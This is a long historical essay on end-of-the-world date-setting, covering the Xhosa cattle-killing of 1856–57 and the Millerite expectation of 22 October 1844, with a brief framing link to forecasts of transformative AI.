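# End-of-the-World Dates: The Harm Done by Acting on Them and What They Teach About AI Forecasts

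## What date-setting is and why a fixed date changes what people do

Date-setting is the practice of naming a day, month or year for the end of the world. Christian writers have done it since at least the third century, mostly by calculating from scripture. Prophets have relied on visions, and secular authors on population curves. The world has not ended on any date reached so far, and most passed quietly. But before a few of them, believers killed their cattle, left crops unharvested, gave away their savings or died. Historians and psychologists have studied those cases closely. The cases are now also used to think about AI, because some critics compare failed prophecy with forecasts of the year transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy or human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

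An apocalyptic movement is a group whose members expect the present order of the world to end soon, by catastrophe, rescue or both. In 847, commoners and clergy in Mainz flocked to a prophetess, Thiota, who had announced that the Last Day would fall within the year. *The Fear of an Apocalyptic Year 1000* (Landes, 2000) retells the episode from a hostile chronicle. Date-setting means predicting the end for a particular time, as Thiota did by naming a year. A preacher who says only that the end is near has not set a date. Disconfirmation is the passing of a predicted date without the predicted event, which in Thiota's case came with the start of 848. An irreversible act is one that cannot be undone if the prediction fails. A farmer who kills his herd has acted irreversibly, but a neighbour who prays through the night can make up the lost sleep.

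### It will come, it will come soon, it will come on this day

People often confuse the claims that the end will come, that it will come soon, and that it will come on a particular day. Landes calls a belief eschatological if the believer expects God to end history at some point with reward and punishment. He calls it apocalyptic if the believer thinks this will happen soon, which can mean anything from "within my lifetime" to "any day now".

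Someone can be sure that the world will end and still refuse to discuss the timing. Augustine, the bishop whose teaching shaped the Latin church's view for centuries, did this, according to *Messianic Restraint*, David P. Goldman's First Things review of Landes's *Heaven on Earth* (2011). Augustine advised against saying "soon", which led to disappointment and loss of faith, and against saying "later", which discouraged the faithful. He held that the end could come at any time and that nobody could know when.

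Many people believe the end of the world is near, but the belief mostly doesn't change what they do. A 2012 poll across 20 countries found that about one person in seven expected the world to end in their lifetime. In the United States it was 22 percent. *Of bats, owls and the Center for Millennial Studies* (1999), a newspaper profile of Landes, gives his estimate that about 60 million North American Christians thought theirs was the last generation and were quietly awaiting the Rapture, when, in some Protestant teaching, God takes believers up to heaven before a time of disaster on earth. Even so, North Americans went on sowing wheat and paying into pensions.

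The reason is how long an act takes to bring a return. Suppose seed and labour cost a farmer a quarter of what the crop will be worth. Sowing is then worthwhile if the chance of a harvest is above one in four. If the farmer is certain that the world will end within thirty years, with every day equally likely, the chance that it ends in the six months before harvest is one in sixty. The chance of a harvest is therefore over 98 percent, so the farmer sows.

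A predicted end date before the harvest changes the calculation. If *p* is the farmer's credence in that date (the probability, from 0 to 1, that the farmer gives it), the chance of a harvest is 1 − *p*, and sowing stops making sense once *p* passes 0.75. The real threshold is higher, because if the world carries on, an unsown field means hunger, which is far worse than losing the seed. A farmer who weighs this properly and still leaves the field bare must be close to certain that the world will end by that date.

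The same logic applies to savings over a longer span. A worker who is sure the world will end within thirty years, but has no date for it, may sensibly stop paying into a pension that starts in thirty-five. It would still be unwise to spend all her savings, because there is an even chance that she will need to pay for rent and food for fifteen years or more. She could plan to spend everything by the end only if she had a date for it.

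The line between "soon" and a date is somewhat blurred. People who believe firmly enough that the end will come "any day now" also expect it before the harvest, and *Of bats, owls and the Center for Millennial Studies* notes that movements of this kind don't need a date. In it, Landes describes what he calls bridge-burning, in which believers give away all they own or, if they farm, do not plant. This is his observation, and he gives no count of cases. A prophet can also demand such acts outright. Religion Dispatches, also reviewing *Heaven on Earth*, recounts how the fifteen-year-old Nongqawuse told the Xhosa of southern Africa in 1856 that the British would leave if they slaughtered their cattle, stopped planting and destroyed their grain. A date probably adds most when a whole community shares it, because everyone then has the same deadline for giving things up.

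### Where the dates come from

Most end dates in the Christian record were calculated from scripture. Landes follows one such calculation, the sabbatical millennium, through the first millennium. It starts from two biblical statements: God made the world in six days and rested on the seventh, and a thousand years are as a day in God's sight. The world would therefore labour for 6,000 years and then enjoy a thousand years of peace. To get a date, a chronicler needed only the age of the world. Around the year 200, Christian writers put the birth of Christ 5,500 years after creation, so the year 6000 would fall in AD 500. A later count, which Eusebius proposed and Jerome translated into Latin, put the birth in year 5199. The same method then gave AD 801, three centuries later.

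Isaac Newton used another rule, in which a prophetic "day" stands for a year. He counted 1,260 years from AD 800 and reached 2060. (William Miller, whose followers expected Christ to return in the 1840s, used the same rule.) Newton added that the end might come later but that he saw no reason for it to come sooner. He meant the date to quiet people who kept predicting the end.

Other dates come from visions, so there is no calculation for anyone to check. Thiota claimed God had revealed the day to her. Margaret Rowen, a Seventh-day Adventist, said the angel Gabriel had told her the world would end at midnight on 13 February 1925.

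People also derive dates from current events. Augustine reports that when Rome fell to the Goths in 410, some people concluded that the year 6000 had arrived. Landes describes believers in this state as seeing every event as a sign meant for them personally. Often, people take only a starting date from the event and calculate the end from there. Some American preachers counted one biblical generation from the founding of Israel in 1948. They took a generation to be forty years, so they expected the end by 1988. The pastor F. Kenton Beshore later used the same method with a generation of seventy or eighty years and expected the Rapture by 2021 at the latest.

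Secular dates tend to come from extending a trend. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth and reported in *Science* that the curve would reach infinity around 13 November 2026. The actual population followed the curve until 1993 and then fell below it, so the forecast had failed decades before its date. In an interview with Knight Ridder (1998), Landes called the fear of mass computer failure at the start of 2000 a "secular apocalypse". He said that its rhetoric appealed entirely to scientific projection and that it offered no redemption.

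### Roosters and owls

Landes divides the people who respond to an expected end into roosters and owls. Roosters crow that dawn is here and try to wake everyone. Owls insist that it is still the middle of the night and that waking people early will only do damage. Owls often share the roosters' belief that the end will come and dispute only the timing, a position church leaders have taken since Paul wrote to calm the Thessalonians. Landes has used the two terms since the 1990s, including throughout *Heaven on Earth*, and Landes, McGhee and O'Leary (2005) built a chapter around them in *Roosters Crow, Owls Hoot*.

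The owls have been right every time, yet they lose ground even as prophecies keep failing. Landes uses the history of the year 6000 to explain why. In the third century, the owls themselves used the date to argue for patience. When a prophet stirred up a crowd, a bishop could reply that the promise was true but three hundred years off. Each short-range prophecy that failed made the distant date seem more credible. By the 400s, the bishops' successors faced a public that had learned the date from the church, and the same date now supported the roosters because less than a century remained.

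The owls' remaining options were poor. They could move the date, and they did so twice. In the early fifth century, Latin writers replaced the old count with the one that put the year 6000 in 801. In the eighth century, as 801 approached, they switched to counting years from the birth of Christ, which on Landes's account is how the year 1000 took on its meaning. The owls could also argue that the year had already passed. One chronicler tried this in 469 and Julian of Toledo tried it in 686, but neither persuaded many people. Or they could say nothing, which owls prefer, but then they respond late. Landes told Knight Ridder that they speak up only when a rooster has started to win the public debate.

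Emotion also works against the owls, because it intensifies as the date approaches. Once the roosters have won over the public, a community enters what Landes calls "apocalyptic time", which Religion Dispatches describes as eager anticipation in which followers find signs and symbols everywhere. Nothing refutes the prediction until the date arrives, so the owls get their best evidence too late for it to help.

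Historians disagree about how far ordinary people in the Middle Ages experienced any of this. Landes has good evidence that chroniclers changed their calendars, but only scraps of evidence about everyone else, such as Thiota's crowd and the monk Bede's complaint that rustics pestered him about how many years were left. He argues that the clergy kept such matters out of writing, and that the surviving accounts come from skeptics who wrote after the date had passed. Bernard McGinn, another historian of the subject, called this underground tradition a figment of Landes's imagination. Alessandro Barbero notes that in 999 two brothers at Tortona, in northern Italy, took a 29-year loan on abbey land, which suggests they didn't expect the world to end within months. Landes's calendar evidence is stronger than his argument about the clergy, which is hard to test because it treats silence as a sign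 of suppression.

Goldman, in First Things, objects to dividing people into owls and roosters. He thinks people of faith are both at once, and that Augustine is a poor example of an owl because he was restless for the end. Chuck Smith, the founder of the Calvary Chapel churches, fits Goldman's description of someone who is both. He expected the end by 1981, admitted he could be wrong, and said he based all his plans on that expectation.

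### How often people act on a date

Compilers have gathered nearly two hundred failed end dates, from the first century to 2025. A typical entry gives a name, a date and perhaps a method, with no sign that anyone gave up a job or a harvest. But people did act on some of them, even some that are now half-forgotten. By one account, 20,000 Londoners left home for higher ground in February 1524 after astrologers predicted a flood.

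Dividing the number of harmful cases by two hundred would not give a reliable measure of the risk, because neither number is good enough. The lists omit every prophet whom nobody wrote about, including, if Landes is right about the medieval clergy, some whom writers ignored on purpose. Where an entry mentions no consequences, believers may have done nothing, or nobody may have recorded what they did. The lists also give a scholar's private calculation the same weight as a campaign that reached millions. These problems limit what anyone can infer from the tally about a new forecast, including one about AI.

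The well-documented cases have a different fault. Writers return to the Xhosa cattle-killing, the Millerites, the Rapture dates of 1992 and 2011 and the deaths at Kanungu in Uganda because the people involved acted on what they believed, or died for it. These cases therefore cannot show how often date-setting does harm, but they are evidence of how the harm comes about once people act, and of who suffers from it.

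## The Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57

Between April 1856 and May 1857, most of the Xhosa, who live in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, killed their cattle, destroyed their stored grain and left their fields unsown. The prophet Nongqawuse had promised that the dead would then rise and bring new herds. About 40,000 people starved. This is by far the highest death toll among well-documented cases of people acting on a predicted date.

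Much of what historians know about the cattle-killing comes from J. B. Peires, whose book *The Dead Will Arise* appeared in 1989. In an earlier article, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, Peires (1986) worked out who obeyed the prophecy and who refused. A companion article, *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987), covers what the believers expected to happen. The fullest Xhosa account is by William Gqoba, a newspaper editor who witnessed the events in his youth, collected elders' memories and published the result in 1888. Bradford and Qotole reprinted his text with an English translation in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)* and used it to challenge Peires on several points.

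### Defeat, land loss and a cattle disease

In 1800 the Xhosa kingdom had perhaps 70,000 people, ruled by chiefs over whom the king had little direct power. It lost large tracts of land to the Cape Colony in the wars of 1812 and 1819, and in 1847 Britain annexed about half of what was left as British Kaffraria. When the Xhosa there rebelled in 1850, imperial troops burned all the crops and captured all the cattle they could find. By the end of the war in 1853, many people had no cattle or seed corn left, and they went to work on white settlers' farms. Sir George Grey, who arrived as governor in late 1854, began replacing the chiefs with British magistrates.

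The cattle disease came on top of this. Lungsickness, a contagious lung infection, arrived at Mossel Bay in September 1853 with a shipload of Friesian bulls and reached Xhosaland along the wagon roads by early 1855. It killed around 100,000 Xhosa cattle. Owners commonly lost 80 percent of their animals, and one chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 out of 2,500. There was no cure, and infected animals could look healthy for months, so a herd might collapse a year and a half after its owner thought the danger had passed. The disease kept spreading even though the Xhosa burned the surrounding pasture and kept strange cattle out, and their king, Sarhili, put more than twenty people to death for witchcraft or for breaking quarantine.

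Lungsickness meant that owners seemed to have less to lose by slaughtering their cattle. Nobody could eat the meat of an animal that had died of it, and the law forbade selling the hide, so an owner who killed early at least got something. A report of October 1855, six months before Nongqawuse's first prophecy, describes people slaughtering their last few cattle "rather than run the risk of losing them by lungsickness". An owner who expected to lose four animals in five gave up only a fraction of the herd's normal worth by slaughtering it.

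The same reasoning does not explain why people destroyed their grain. Drought and blight had damaged the sorghum, but lungsickness could not harm grain already stored in pits, and a family without cattle needed that grain more than ever. Destroying it and then not planting took a much stronger belief than killing a herd that was probably going to die.

Peires argues that the belief made sense to people at the time. The Xhosa blamed an epidemic of this size on witchcraft or on wrongdoing that had angered the ancestors, and they usually responded by sacrificing cattle. Executing witches hadn't stopped the epidemic, which suggested that everyone was at fault. People also thought of the dead as still present, and missionaries had been preaching a bodily resurrection since the 1810s. An earlier prophet, Nxele, had combined these ideas around 1818. He told people to slaughter their red cattle and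 destroy their corn, and promised that the ancestors and new herds would come up from a cavern under a rock. By October 1855 five more prophets were giving similar orders in districts where cattle were dying. Some of them had heard that Russia was beating Britain in the Crimean War, and said that the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors returning to free the country.

### Nongqawuse's vision and the king's endorsement

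Nongqawuse lived near the mouth of the Gxarha river, just outside British Kaffraria, in the part of the country that Sarhili still ruled independently. In Gqoba's telling, she and a younger girl were scaring birds off the crops when two men approached them and gave the names of people who had died long before. The men said that the whole nation was about to rise from the dead. They said the living must kill all their cattle, because people who practised witchcraft had reared them with defiled hands. People should also stop cultivating, dig new grain pits, build new houses and cattle folds, and weave strong doors. The girls took the message home, and everyone laughed. The next day the strangers came back and told the girls to have the chiefs summoned.

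Her uncle Mhlakaza went with a party of men to see the strangers, but they did not appear. Only the two girls could hear them, and the girls reported what they heard. From then on, Nongqawuse and Mhlakaza received visitors together. They took them to reedy places on the river and pointed out dark shapes in the water as the "new people", who would rise once the last animal was dead.

Sarhili sent a kinsman to investigate and later went himself. Gqoba describes a large royal delegation watching a dark mass move back and forth far out in the waves, after which "all the people believed for the first time". Bradford and Qotole point out that documents from the time record so large a gathering only towards the end of the movement, not at the start. Sarhili certainly came to believe, though. Lungsickness had broken out in the homesteads next to his own in April 1856, the month Nongqawuse began to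 prophesy, and she was offering him herds free of it. He ordered his people to kill their cattle, destroy their corn and leave the fields alone. He couldn't compel the other chiefs to do the same, but his moral authority was enormous.

Not everyone who went to the river was persuaded. Mjuza, Nxele's son, expected his father to come back from the dead and was ready to believe Nongqawuse. He visited her, decided she was a fake and became one of her most effective opponents. Most Xhosa never went, and had to choose between reports of miracles and reports of fraud. Even Sarhili hedged at first, killing cattle faster than people could eat them but keeping his corn.

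### Five dates in nine months

Nongqawuse set the first date for the middle of August 1856. (Peires gives the 15th in one article and the 16th in the other.) Before then, many believers sold their cattle instead of killing them, and the prophets seem to have accepted this as a way of getting rid of the animals. Prices were low, but a family that had sold its herd had money for food.

When the day passed, Sarhili announced that the prophecy had failed because people had sold their animals instead of sacrificing them. Nongqawuse said that believers could still trade in meat and hides, but had to keep the "breath" of each animal, which went up to the spirits when it was sacrificed, so that the animal could rise again. Believers then stopped selling live cattle for a proper price, and instead sacrificed them and sold the hides for almost nothing. Selling live cattle had been the only way to obey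 the prophecy and still have something to live on, and the explanation for the first failure ruled it out.

The believers also briefly thought they had been wrong to exclude white people. Word spread that the settlers should kill their cattle too, and believers urged a white missionary to give up witchcraft. They dropped the idea when the colony responded with hostility.

New prophecies followed in September, and the cattle-killing increased among the Ngqika, a group of chiefdoms in British Kaffraria that had mostly held back. Phatho's people refused to plant during the sowing season but bought new spades and hoes for the time the prophecies promised. Predictions for November and January also failed.

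The next date was 18 February 1857. According to Pitcher's history for travellers, Sarhili returned from a long talk with Nongqawuse and Mhlakaza and announced that the new world would begin in eight days. Gqoba calls the date "the eighth day". The sun was supposed to rise red and sink straight back down, and wild beasts would roam in the darkness, so everyone had to shut themselves in. The believers fastened their many doors and spent the day peering out through the gaps. The sun crossed the sky as usual, and those who had never believed went on with their work.

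By then some people were living on stolen cattle. Gqoba says the next morning the young and strong went off to find out what had happened elsewhere, leaving the dying and the children behind. A group of old women from Ngxwangu waited a few days and then set out on foot for a mission station. Some fell on the way, and the others walked past without helping.

Nongqawuse kept the movement going after the great disappointment, until a last failure in May. Feni, a Ngqika chief who had opposed her for almost a year, started slaughtering his cattle in April 1857, two months after the disappointment, because lungsickness had reached his herd. Futshane, an old councillor who had held out for over a year, suddenly began killing his cattle so furiously that his son fled with his own herd.

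### Why each failure led to more killing

In most end-of-the-world predictions, the event will come whatever people do. Thiota's Last Day, for example, was going to come whether or not anyone in Mainz repented. Nongqawuse's promise was conditional. The new cattle could not mix with polluted ones, so they would not rise until all the old ones were dead. As long as anyone still had a cow, believers could explain why the new cattle had not appeared, and that explanation gave them a reason to kill more.

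This meant that people could test the prophecy only by killing all their cattle. Slaughtering a tenth of a village's herds would not have shown whether the dead would return. Peires points out that the people who sensibly kept their cattle also delayed the discovery that the prophecy was false. If everyone had obeyed by August, the excuse that some had disobeyed would have run out before the sowing season, but no herds would have been left.

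The condition also made believers see a neighbour's caution as harm to themselves. Someone who wrongly ignores an ordinary prediction is the one who suffers, but believers thought a Xhosa man who ignored this one was keeping everybody's parents in the grave. Peires records that when people told Smith, the unbelieving son of the chief Mhala, that keeping his herd would kill his father, he replied that he would sooner kill his father than the cattle. Believers were called *amathamba*, the soft ones, where softness meant putting duty to others above oneself. Those who refused were called *amagogotya*, the hard ones, a word that dictionaries usually define as stingy or disloyal.

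Pressure on those who resisted the killing rose with each missed date, until the country was close to civil war. Believers tried to kill the resisters' cattle and tear up their gardens. Gqoba writes that relatives with stabbing spears forced many people to slaughter against their will. Wives went back to their parents when husbands insisted on planting, and a colonial official thought that women had become the movement's strongest supporters by December. Kama, a Christian chief who opposed the killing, lost most of his people to a nephew who supported it. In Mhala's chiefdom, the old councillors had opposed it from the start, but seven of the ten most senior eventually slaughtered. Gxabagxaba, a wealthy councillor of Sarhili's, also gave in, but said openly that he was obeying his chief and did not believe the prophets. He lost his mind and died soon afterwards.

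Counting the people who killed their cattle therefore doesn't tell us how many believed. Gqoba mentions others who killed only part of their herds because they were unconvinced but afraid of their chiefs. This was a reasonable hedge for one household but close to the worst outcome for the nation, because it used up much of the food and still let the prophets blame their failure on the cattle left alive.

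### The dead, the displaced and the land

The usual figure of 400,000 cattle killed comes from a letter that Charles Brownlee, the British commissioner to the Ngqika, wrote on 7 January 1857. He was in a good position to know, but he can't have counted animals across the whole country, and he was writing six weeks before the February date. The figure of 40,000 deaths by starvation comes from a Cape newspaper report of March 1858 and from Robert Gray, the Anglican bishop. Peires says both numbers agree with his own estimates. He thinks at least another 40,000 people left home to look for food. Some later accounts put the deaths at 80,000, possibly because they added the displaced to the dead.

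The number of displaced people is better documented, because 29,142 Xhosa had registered for work in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857. The register omits anyone who crossed the border illegally or took refuge with neighbouring African peoples. Peires also writes that by May 1857 some 80 percent of the Xhosa were dead or wandering in search of food. If about 80,000 people had died or left, the population would have been roughly 100,000.

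According to official population returns, only 16.6 percent of the men present in the seven worst-hit chiefdoms of British Kaffraria in January 1857 were still there in December. In one of these chiefdoms, led by the Ngqika chief Sandile, the number fell from about 6,700 to 798. The returns don't separate men who had died from those who had gone elsewhere.

Peires uses the same returns for his best-known estimate, that at least 85 percent of men sided with the believers. He assumes that the men who disappeared were believers who had run out of food, and that those who stayed were mostly unbelievers. He notes that this misses some believing chiefs and their associates, who also stayed. It would also count as believers any unbelievers who left between the two counts, and Gqoba says that most of the *amagogotya* eventually fled from the violence. The seven chiefdoms were also the most affected,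 so the figure is unlikely to hold for the Xhosa as a whole, although Peires's 1987 article applies it to them. A large majority did take part, but 85 percent is more precise than the evidence allows.

The famine gave Grey most of what he had been trying to get. Tens of thousands of Xhosa now had to work for wages, as he had wanted, and Pitcher describes a massive programme of labour "recruitment" that took thousands of them across the border. Grey had also wanted to break the chiefs, and the colony now arrested many of them and put two of the most important, Mhala and Maqoma, on trial. Bradford and Qotole report that from February 1857 the authorities formed small armed bands, mostly of unbelievers under colonial command, for what officials called "clearing out the cattle-killers". The bands burned as they went, and Gqoba says that they drove off people who were still alive in their ruined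 homesteads and that officials later claimed these people had abandoned the land. Sarhili, who had never been a British subject, lost most of his country in this way. Almost all the land the Xhosa still held went to white settlers or to the Cape government's African allies.

### Whose plot, and whose prophecy

Grey justified the seizures by saying that the chiefs had planned the cattle-killing. On this theory, they had their people destroy their food so that, with nothing left to lose and no cattle to guard, they would attack the colony. Historians had to take the theory seriously because the archives contain a great deal of official evidence for it. Peires, in *The Late Great Plot*, examined that evidence and concluded that there was no plot, and that the documents are better evidence about Grey than about the Xhosa. One letter he cites is especially hard to reconcile with the governor's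 claim. In September 1856, with the killing well under way, Grey told London that he had visited the leading chiefs himself and was absolutely sure that "no disturbances will take place". His chief commissioner implicated Moshoeshoe, king of the neighbouring Basotho, in a dispatch dated 20 March 1857, a month after the February date had failed.

Gqoba had already argued in 1888 that the cattle-killing was not a preparation for war. The Xhosa knew how to prepare for war, he wrote, but in 1856 nobody was strengthening shields, forging weapons or having war doctors treat the men. They were building houses, digging grain pits and cutting milk sacks. The chiefs who went to prison all said they had killed their own cattle on their own land and waited for the dead. He thought the talk of war began afterwards, when unbelievers mocked the starving and tried to please the Europeans. A reader wrote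 to the newspaper to ask how an army could fight after destroying its own food. Gqoba was arguing a case thirty years later, and he admitted that Phatho's hungry followers had robbed wagons on the road from East London, though famine would have led people to rob wagons for food anyway.

Many Xhosa have believed that Governor Grey set up the prophecy to trick their forefathers, and Peires reported in 1987 that most still did. Grey profited from the disaster, but that doesn't show he caused it, and the prophecy's main ideas were circulating decades before he reached the Cape. A passage in Gqoba has sometimes seemed to support the theory. It mentions a ruler named Grey, also called Satan, on a grey horse, and Peires took it as Gqoba's hint that the governor was using Nongqawuse. Bradford and Qotole read the original as Nongqawuse's own speech, telling people that anyone who refused to slaughter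 belonged to Grey. That would make her his enemy rather than his instrument.

Peires's critics agree with him that neither side plotted the killing, but disagree about who led it and what set it off. Peires identified Mhlakaza, Nongqawuse's uncle, as Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert who had been a servant to an Anglican archdeacon and knew most of the liturgy by heart. He came to see Mhlakaza as the movement's main driver. In the subtitle of *Raising the dead* (2007), Davies calls that identification a delusion. Bradford and Qotole object more broadly to giving Mhlakaza the leading part. Gqoba flatly denied that Mhlakaza was the principal figure, and called Nongqawuse an *igogo*, a recognised kind of seer. Bradford and Qotole add that a 1915 dictionary defines the verb *gogotya* as refusing to believe or obey an *igogo*. If that is the root, "stingy" is a misleading translation.

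Peires builds a social explanation on this translation. He sees the unbelievers as largely men who had profited from the colonial market and no longer felt bound to share. Soga, a leading unbeliever in Sandile's chiefdom, sold his corn and meat, which by custom he should have given away. Six of Sandile's 28 second-rank headmen, about a fifth, were definitely unbelievers, compared with perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the men in the chiefdom. The higher share among headmen fits his explanation, but six is a small number, and wealthier people had more to lose by slaughtering their cattle, whatever they thought about sharing.

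The cause of the movement is harder to settle. Peires argues that lungsickness was necessary but not sufficient. The Mfengu, African allies of the colony, lost as many as nine cattle in ten and still refused to kill the rest. Land loss explains less, since Sarhili, Mhala and Phatho led the killing and had lost no land in the war of 1850–53. Bradford and Qotole reply that the Xhosa writers of 1888 barely mention the epidemic and say much more about the poison, or witchcraft, that people blamed for individual deaths. That is weak evidence against Peires, because those writers were arguing about whether there had been a war plot and had little reason to discuss cattle disease. Letters from 1855 and 1856 show that the first prophecies appeared in the districts where herds were already dying.

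Still, "could not have happened without" is a strong claim to base on so few chiefdoms. Peires's best example is Anta, the only Xhosa chief whose people took no part at all. Peires says lungsickness never reached Anta's herds, but his own table lists Anta's losses as light. He also suggests that the other Ngqika chiefdoms joined late because the disease reached them late, but concedes that there is no record of when it became widespread among them.

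## The Millerites and 22 October 1844

William Miller, a farmer from Low Hampton in New York State, calculated that Christ would return about 1843. By October 1844, most of his followers, the Millerites, expected him on the 22nd. Some of them had left their crops in the fields, closed their shops or given away property. They lost far less than the Xhosa did, but because they ran their own newspapers, we can trace how an approximate year became a single day and what people did differently afterward.

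### 2,300 days from 457 BC

Miller spent twelve years as a deist, believing in a creator but thinking the Bible was a human invention. He became a Christian again in 1816. When a friend challenged him with his old deist arguments, he promised to reconcile all the Bible's apparent contradictions or go back to deism. Miller describes in *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845) how he read from Genesis onwards, verse by verse, with an index of the Bible's words. After two years he had a date for the end of the world, though he says he had not been looking for one.

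The date came mainly from Daniel 8:14, "Unto two thousand and three hundred days; then shall the sanctuary be cleansed." Miller expected Christ to return and cleanse the earth by fire. To date that event, he needed to know how long the 2,300 days were and when they began.

Miller read each day as a year, as Newton had. Passages in Numbers and Ezekiel equate a day with a year, and Miller thought history had confirmed the rule. Daniel 9 allots seventy weeks, or 490 days, to a period that starts with an order to rebuild Jerusalem and includes the coming of the Messiah. By the usual chronology, that period had lasted 490 years.

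Daniel 8 gives no starting year for the 2,300 days, so Miller argued that they began together with the seventy weeks, which he read as 490 years. The chronologies he trusted put that beginning in 457 BC, under the Persian king Artaxerxes. LeRoy Froom, an Adventist historian, explains in *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* that Miller took the crucifixion, in AD 33, as the end of the 490 years and subtracted 33 from 490 to get 457. He then subtracted 457 from 2,300 to get 1843.

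Miller also arrived at 1843 from two other biblical periods. He counted 2,520 years of foreign rule over God's people from the captivity of King Manasseh in 677 BC, and 1,335 years from AD 508, when he thought the supremacy of the popes began. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three counts rely on the day-year rule and would fail if it were wrong. Miller also had some freedom to choose each starting date. He later admitted that where chronologers differed by a few years, he had taken the earliest date, partly because he wanted to watch for the earliest time Christ might come.

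Miller reached his conclusion in 1818 and spent five years testing it against objections. By his own account, he then felt he had to warn people but resisted the feeling for nine more years. His first articles appeared in a Vermont newspaper in 1832. The movement grew quickly only after 1840, when Joshua Himes, a Boston minister, started a newspaper for it. Miller estimated that he gave 4,000 lectures in 500 towns.

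### From "about 1843" to a single day

Miller's published lectures had "about the year 1843" on the title page, and he told audiences that the date was right only if he had made no mistake. In 1842 some of his fellow preachers announced the exact year and criticised him for saying "if". Newspapers reported that he had named 23 April. That December he published a prediction that Christ would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. By his own account, he became more precise partly because his allies wanted more certainty and newspapers had attributed to him a day he had never named.

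The range of dates passed, Miller acknowledged his error, and many people left. Those who stayed still believed that Christ would come very soon, but most gave up calculating when. In its issue of 30 October 1844, the Advent Herald, as Himes's paper was by then called, complained that "multitudes" of believers had soon begun making plans that they would not have made if they had expected Christ that year. Without a date, they went back to ordinary life, even though they still believed that the end was near.

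Samuel Snow, a Millerite preacher, supplied a new date, starting with a correction to the arithmetic. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives 1843, but the count ends that year only if it starts on the first day of 457 BC. If it starts later that year, it ends partway through 1844. In *Behold, the Bridegroom Cometh; Go Ye Out to Meet Him*, a four-page paper of 22 August 1844, Snow argued that the Jews began rebuilding Jerusalem's street and wall in the autumn of 457 BC, so the 2,300 years would end in the autumn of 1844. He also revived the year 6000, adding 153 years to the standard Protestant count of the world's age to make that year fall in 1844 too.

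Snow worked out the day from the Jewish festivals, which Christians read as foreshadowing what Christ would do. The spring festivals, he wrote, had been fulfilled on their exact dates. Christ died at the hour of the Passover sacrifice and rose on the day of the first fruits, and the Holy Spirit descended at Pentecost. The autumn festivals were still unfulfilled. On the Day of Atonement, the tenth day of the seventh month, the high priest went into the innermost room of the sanctuary and came out again to bless the people. Snow believed this foreshadowed Christ's return from heaven, and concluded that "on that day Jesus will certainly come". He used the calendar of the Karaites, a Jewish group whose year, by his account, began a month later than the rabbis' so that the barley would be ripe for the spring offering. In that calendar, the tenth day of the seventh month fell on 22 October.

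An obvious objection to setting a date was that Jesus says in Mark's gospel that nobody knows the day or the hour, not even the Son. Snow replied that "know" here means "make known". On this reading, the verse means only that the Father announces the date, and Snow believed that the Father had done so in the Old Testament.

Snow also had an explanation for the failure in March, and anyone who accepted it could count the failed date as evidence for the new one. He used a parable of Jesus in which ten virgins fall asleep because a bridegroom is late, and a cry at midnight wakes them. According to *Seventh Month Movement*, an encyclopedia-style article, Snow reckoned the delay from spring to autumn as half a prophetic day, or one night, because a prophetic day stood for a year. Midnight therefore fell at midsummer, when his own message began to spread.

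### Why the day moved people when the range had not

*The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* quotes an eyewitness to both campaigns, who wrote that farmers were now leaving their crops standing, and mechanics their shops, to go out and warn people. He said he had seen nothing like it when the message was "1843". He was an enthusiast, but others in the movement also noticed the difference.

Part of the explanation is that an exact date changed whether farm work seemed worth doing. A farmer who was certain of Miller's range, and thought each day in it equally likely, would have seen about an even chance of reaching a September harvest when he sowed in the spring of 1843, so sowing still made sense. A farmer who was certain of 22 October 1844 could get his hay and grain in before that day, but he would expect the world to end before the winter, when he would need them.

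Some believers stopped farming before Snow's date reached them, so the exact day was only part of the cause. The Advent Herald reported that Snow had preached his date in New York and Philadelphia in the spring and summer and persuaded many people, but with little visible effect until July. In northern New Hampshire, some believers had already left their fields uncultivated early in the season because they felt that Christ would come before another winter. Around the middle of July, others who had sown went out to cut their grass and found they could not go on. The expectation that Christ would come before winter was evidently precise enough for some farmers to act on. These local movements met Snow's date at a camp meeting in Exeter, New Hampshire, in August, and the combined movement then spread to the rest of the Millerites. Snow's date was probably the main reason scattered believers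 came to share a deadline.

The date also made belief easy to display. According to the Herald, farmers left their crops standing "to show their faith by their works", and so to condemn a world that did not believe. Harvesting would have taken only labour, but it would have looked like doubt to their neighbours. Miller later objected that some people had made belief in the date a test of salvation.

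Miller himself was among the last to accept the date, on 6 October, just sixteen days before it. He had drawn attention to the seventh month in a letter of May 1843, but only as a probable time, to answer people who were fixing on days in the spring. He spent the summer of 1844 lecturing in the West. According to Froom's *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, Miller and Himes were in Ohio as Snow's message spread and were uneasy about it.

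In his *Apology* he says he saw how widely the belief had spread, thought the time a probable one, and decided that the movement was God's work. He does not credit a new argument with changing his mind. The Herald's editors reasoned the same way. They had planned to take no part, but concluded that a belief which spread so fast, and against the wishes of its leaders, could not come from human beings. When mobs attacked Millerite meetings in several cities on about the first day of the Jewish seventh month, the editors took the timing as further evidence that this was the right month. The leaders were treating their followers' conviction as evidence, although nobody had learned anything new about 457 BC.

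### What believers did, and how many

The Herald's office also acted on the date. It printed about 100,000 copies of its 16 October issue on two power presses, gave them away, and published nothing on the 23rd. Himes wrote in several Boston papers that the believers had "hazarded all on that expectation". Many of them stopped ordinary business for the last ten days, and some settled their debts. American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2025) says that thousands gathered on 22 October and that many of them had given away or abandoned their property.

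Some of the money went into the campaign. A correspondent of the *New York Herald* reported a rumour that Himes faced arrest for obtaining money by false pretences, after some donors had given nearly everything they owned to spread the message. The correspondent thought Himes was honest. The *Advent Herald* reprinted the report and replied that it had seen neither an officer nor a warrant. Even if Himes kept none of the money, the donors could not recover what had been spent on printing.

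At least one subscriber paid for the paper beyond the predicted end of the world. Its list of letters received by 26 October includes one from A. Webb, whose two dollars paid for the paper until October 1845. Webb may have written after the 22nd, or may never have accepted the date.

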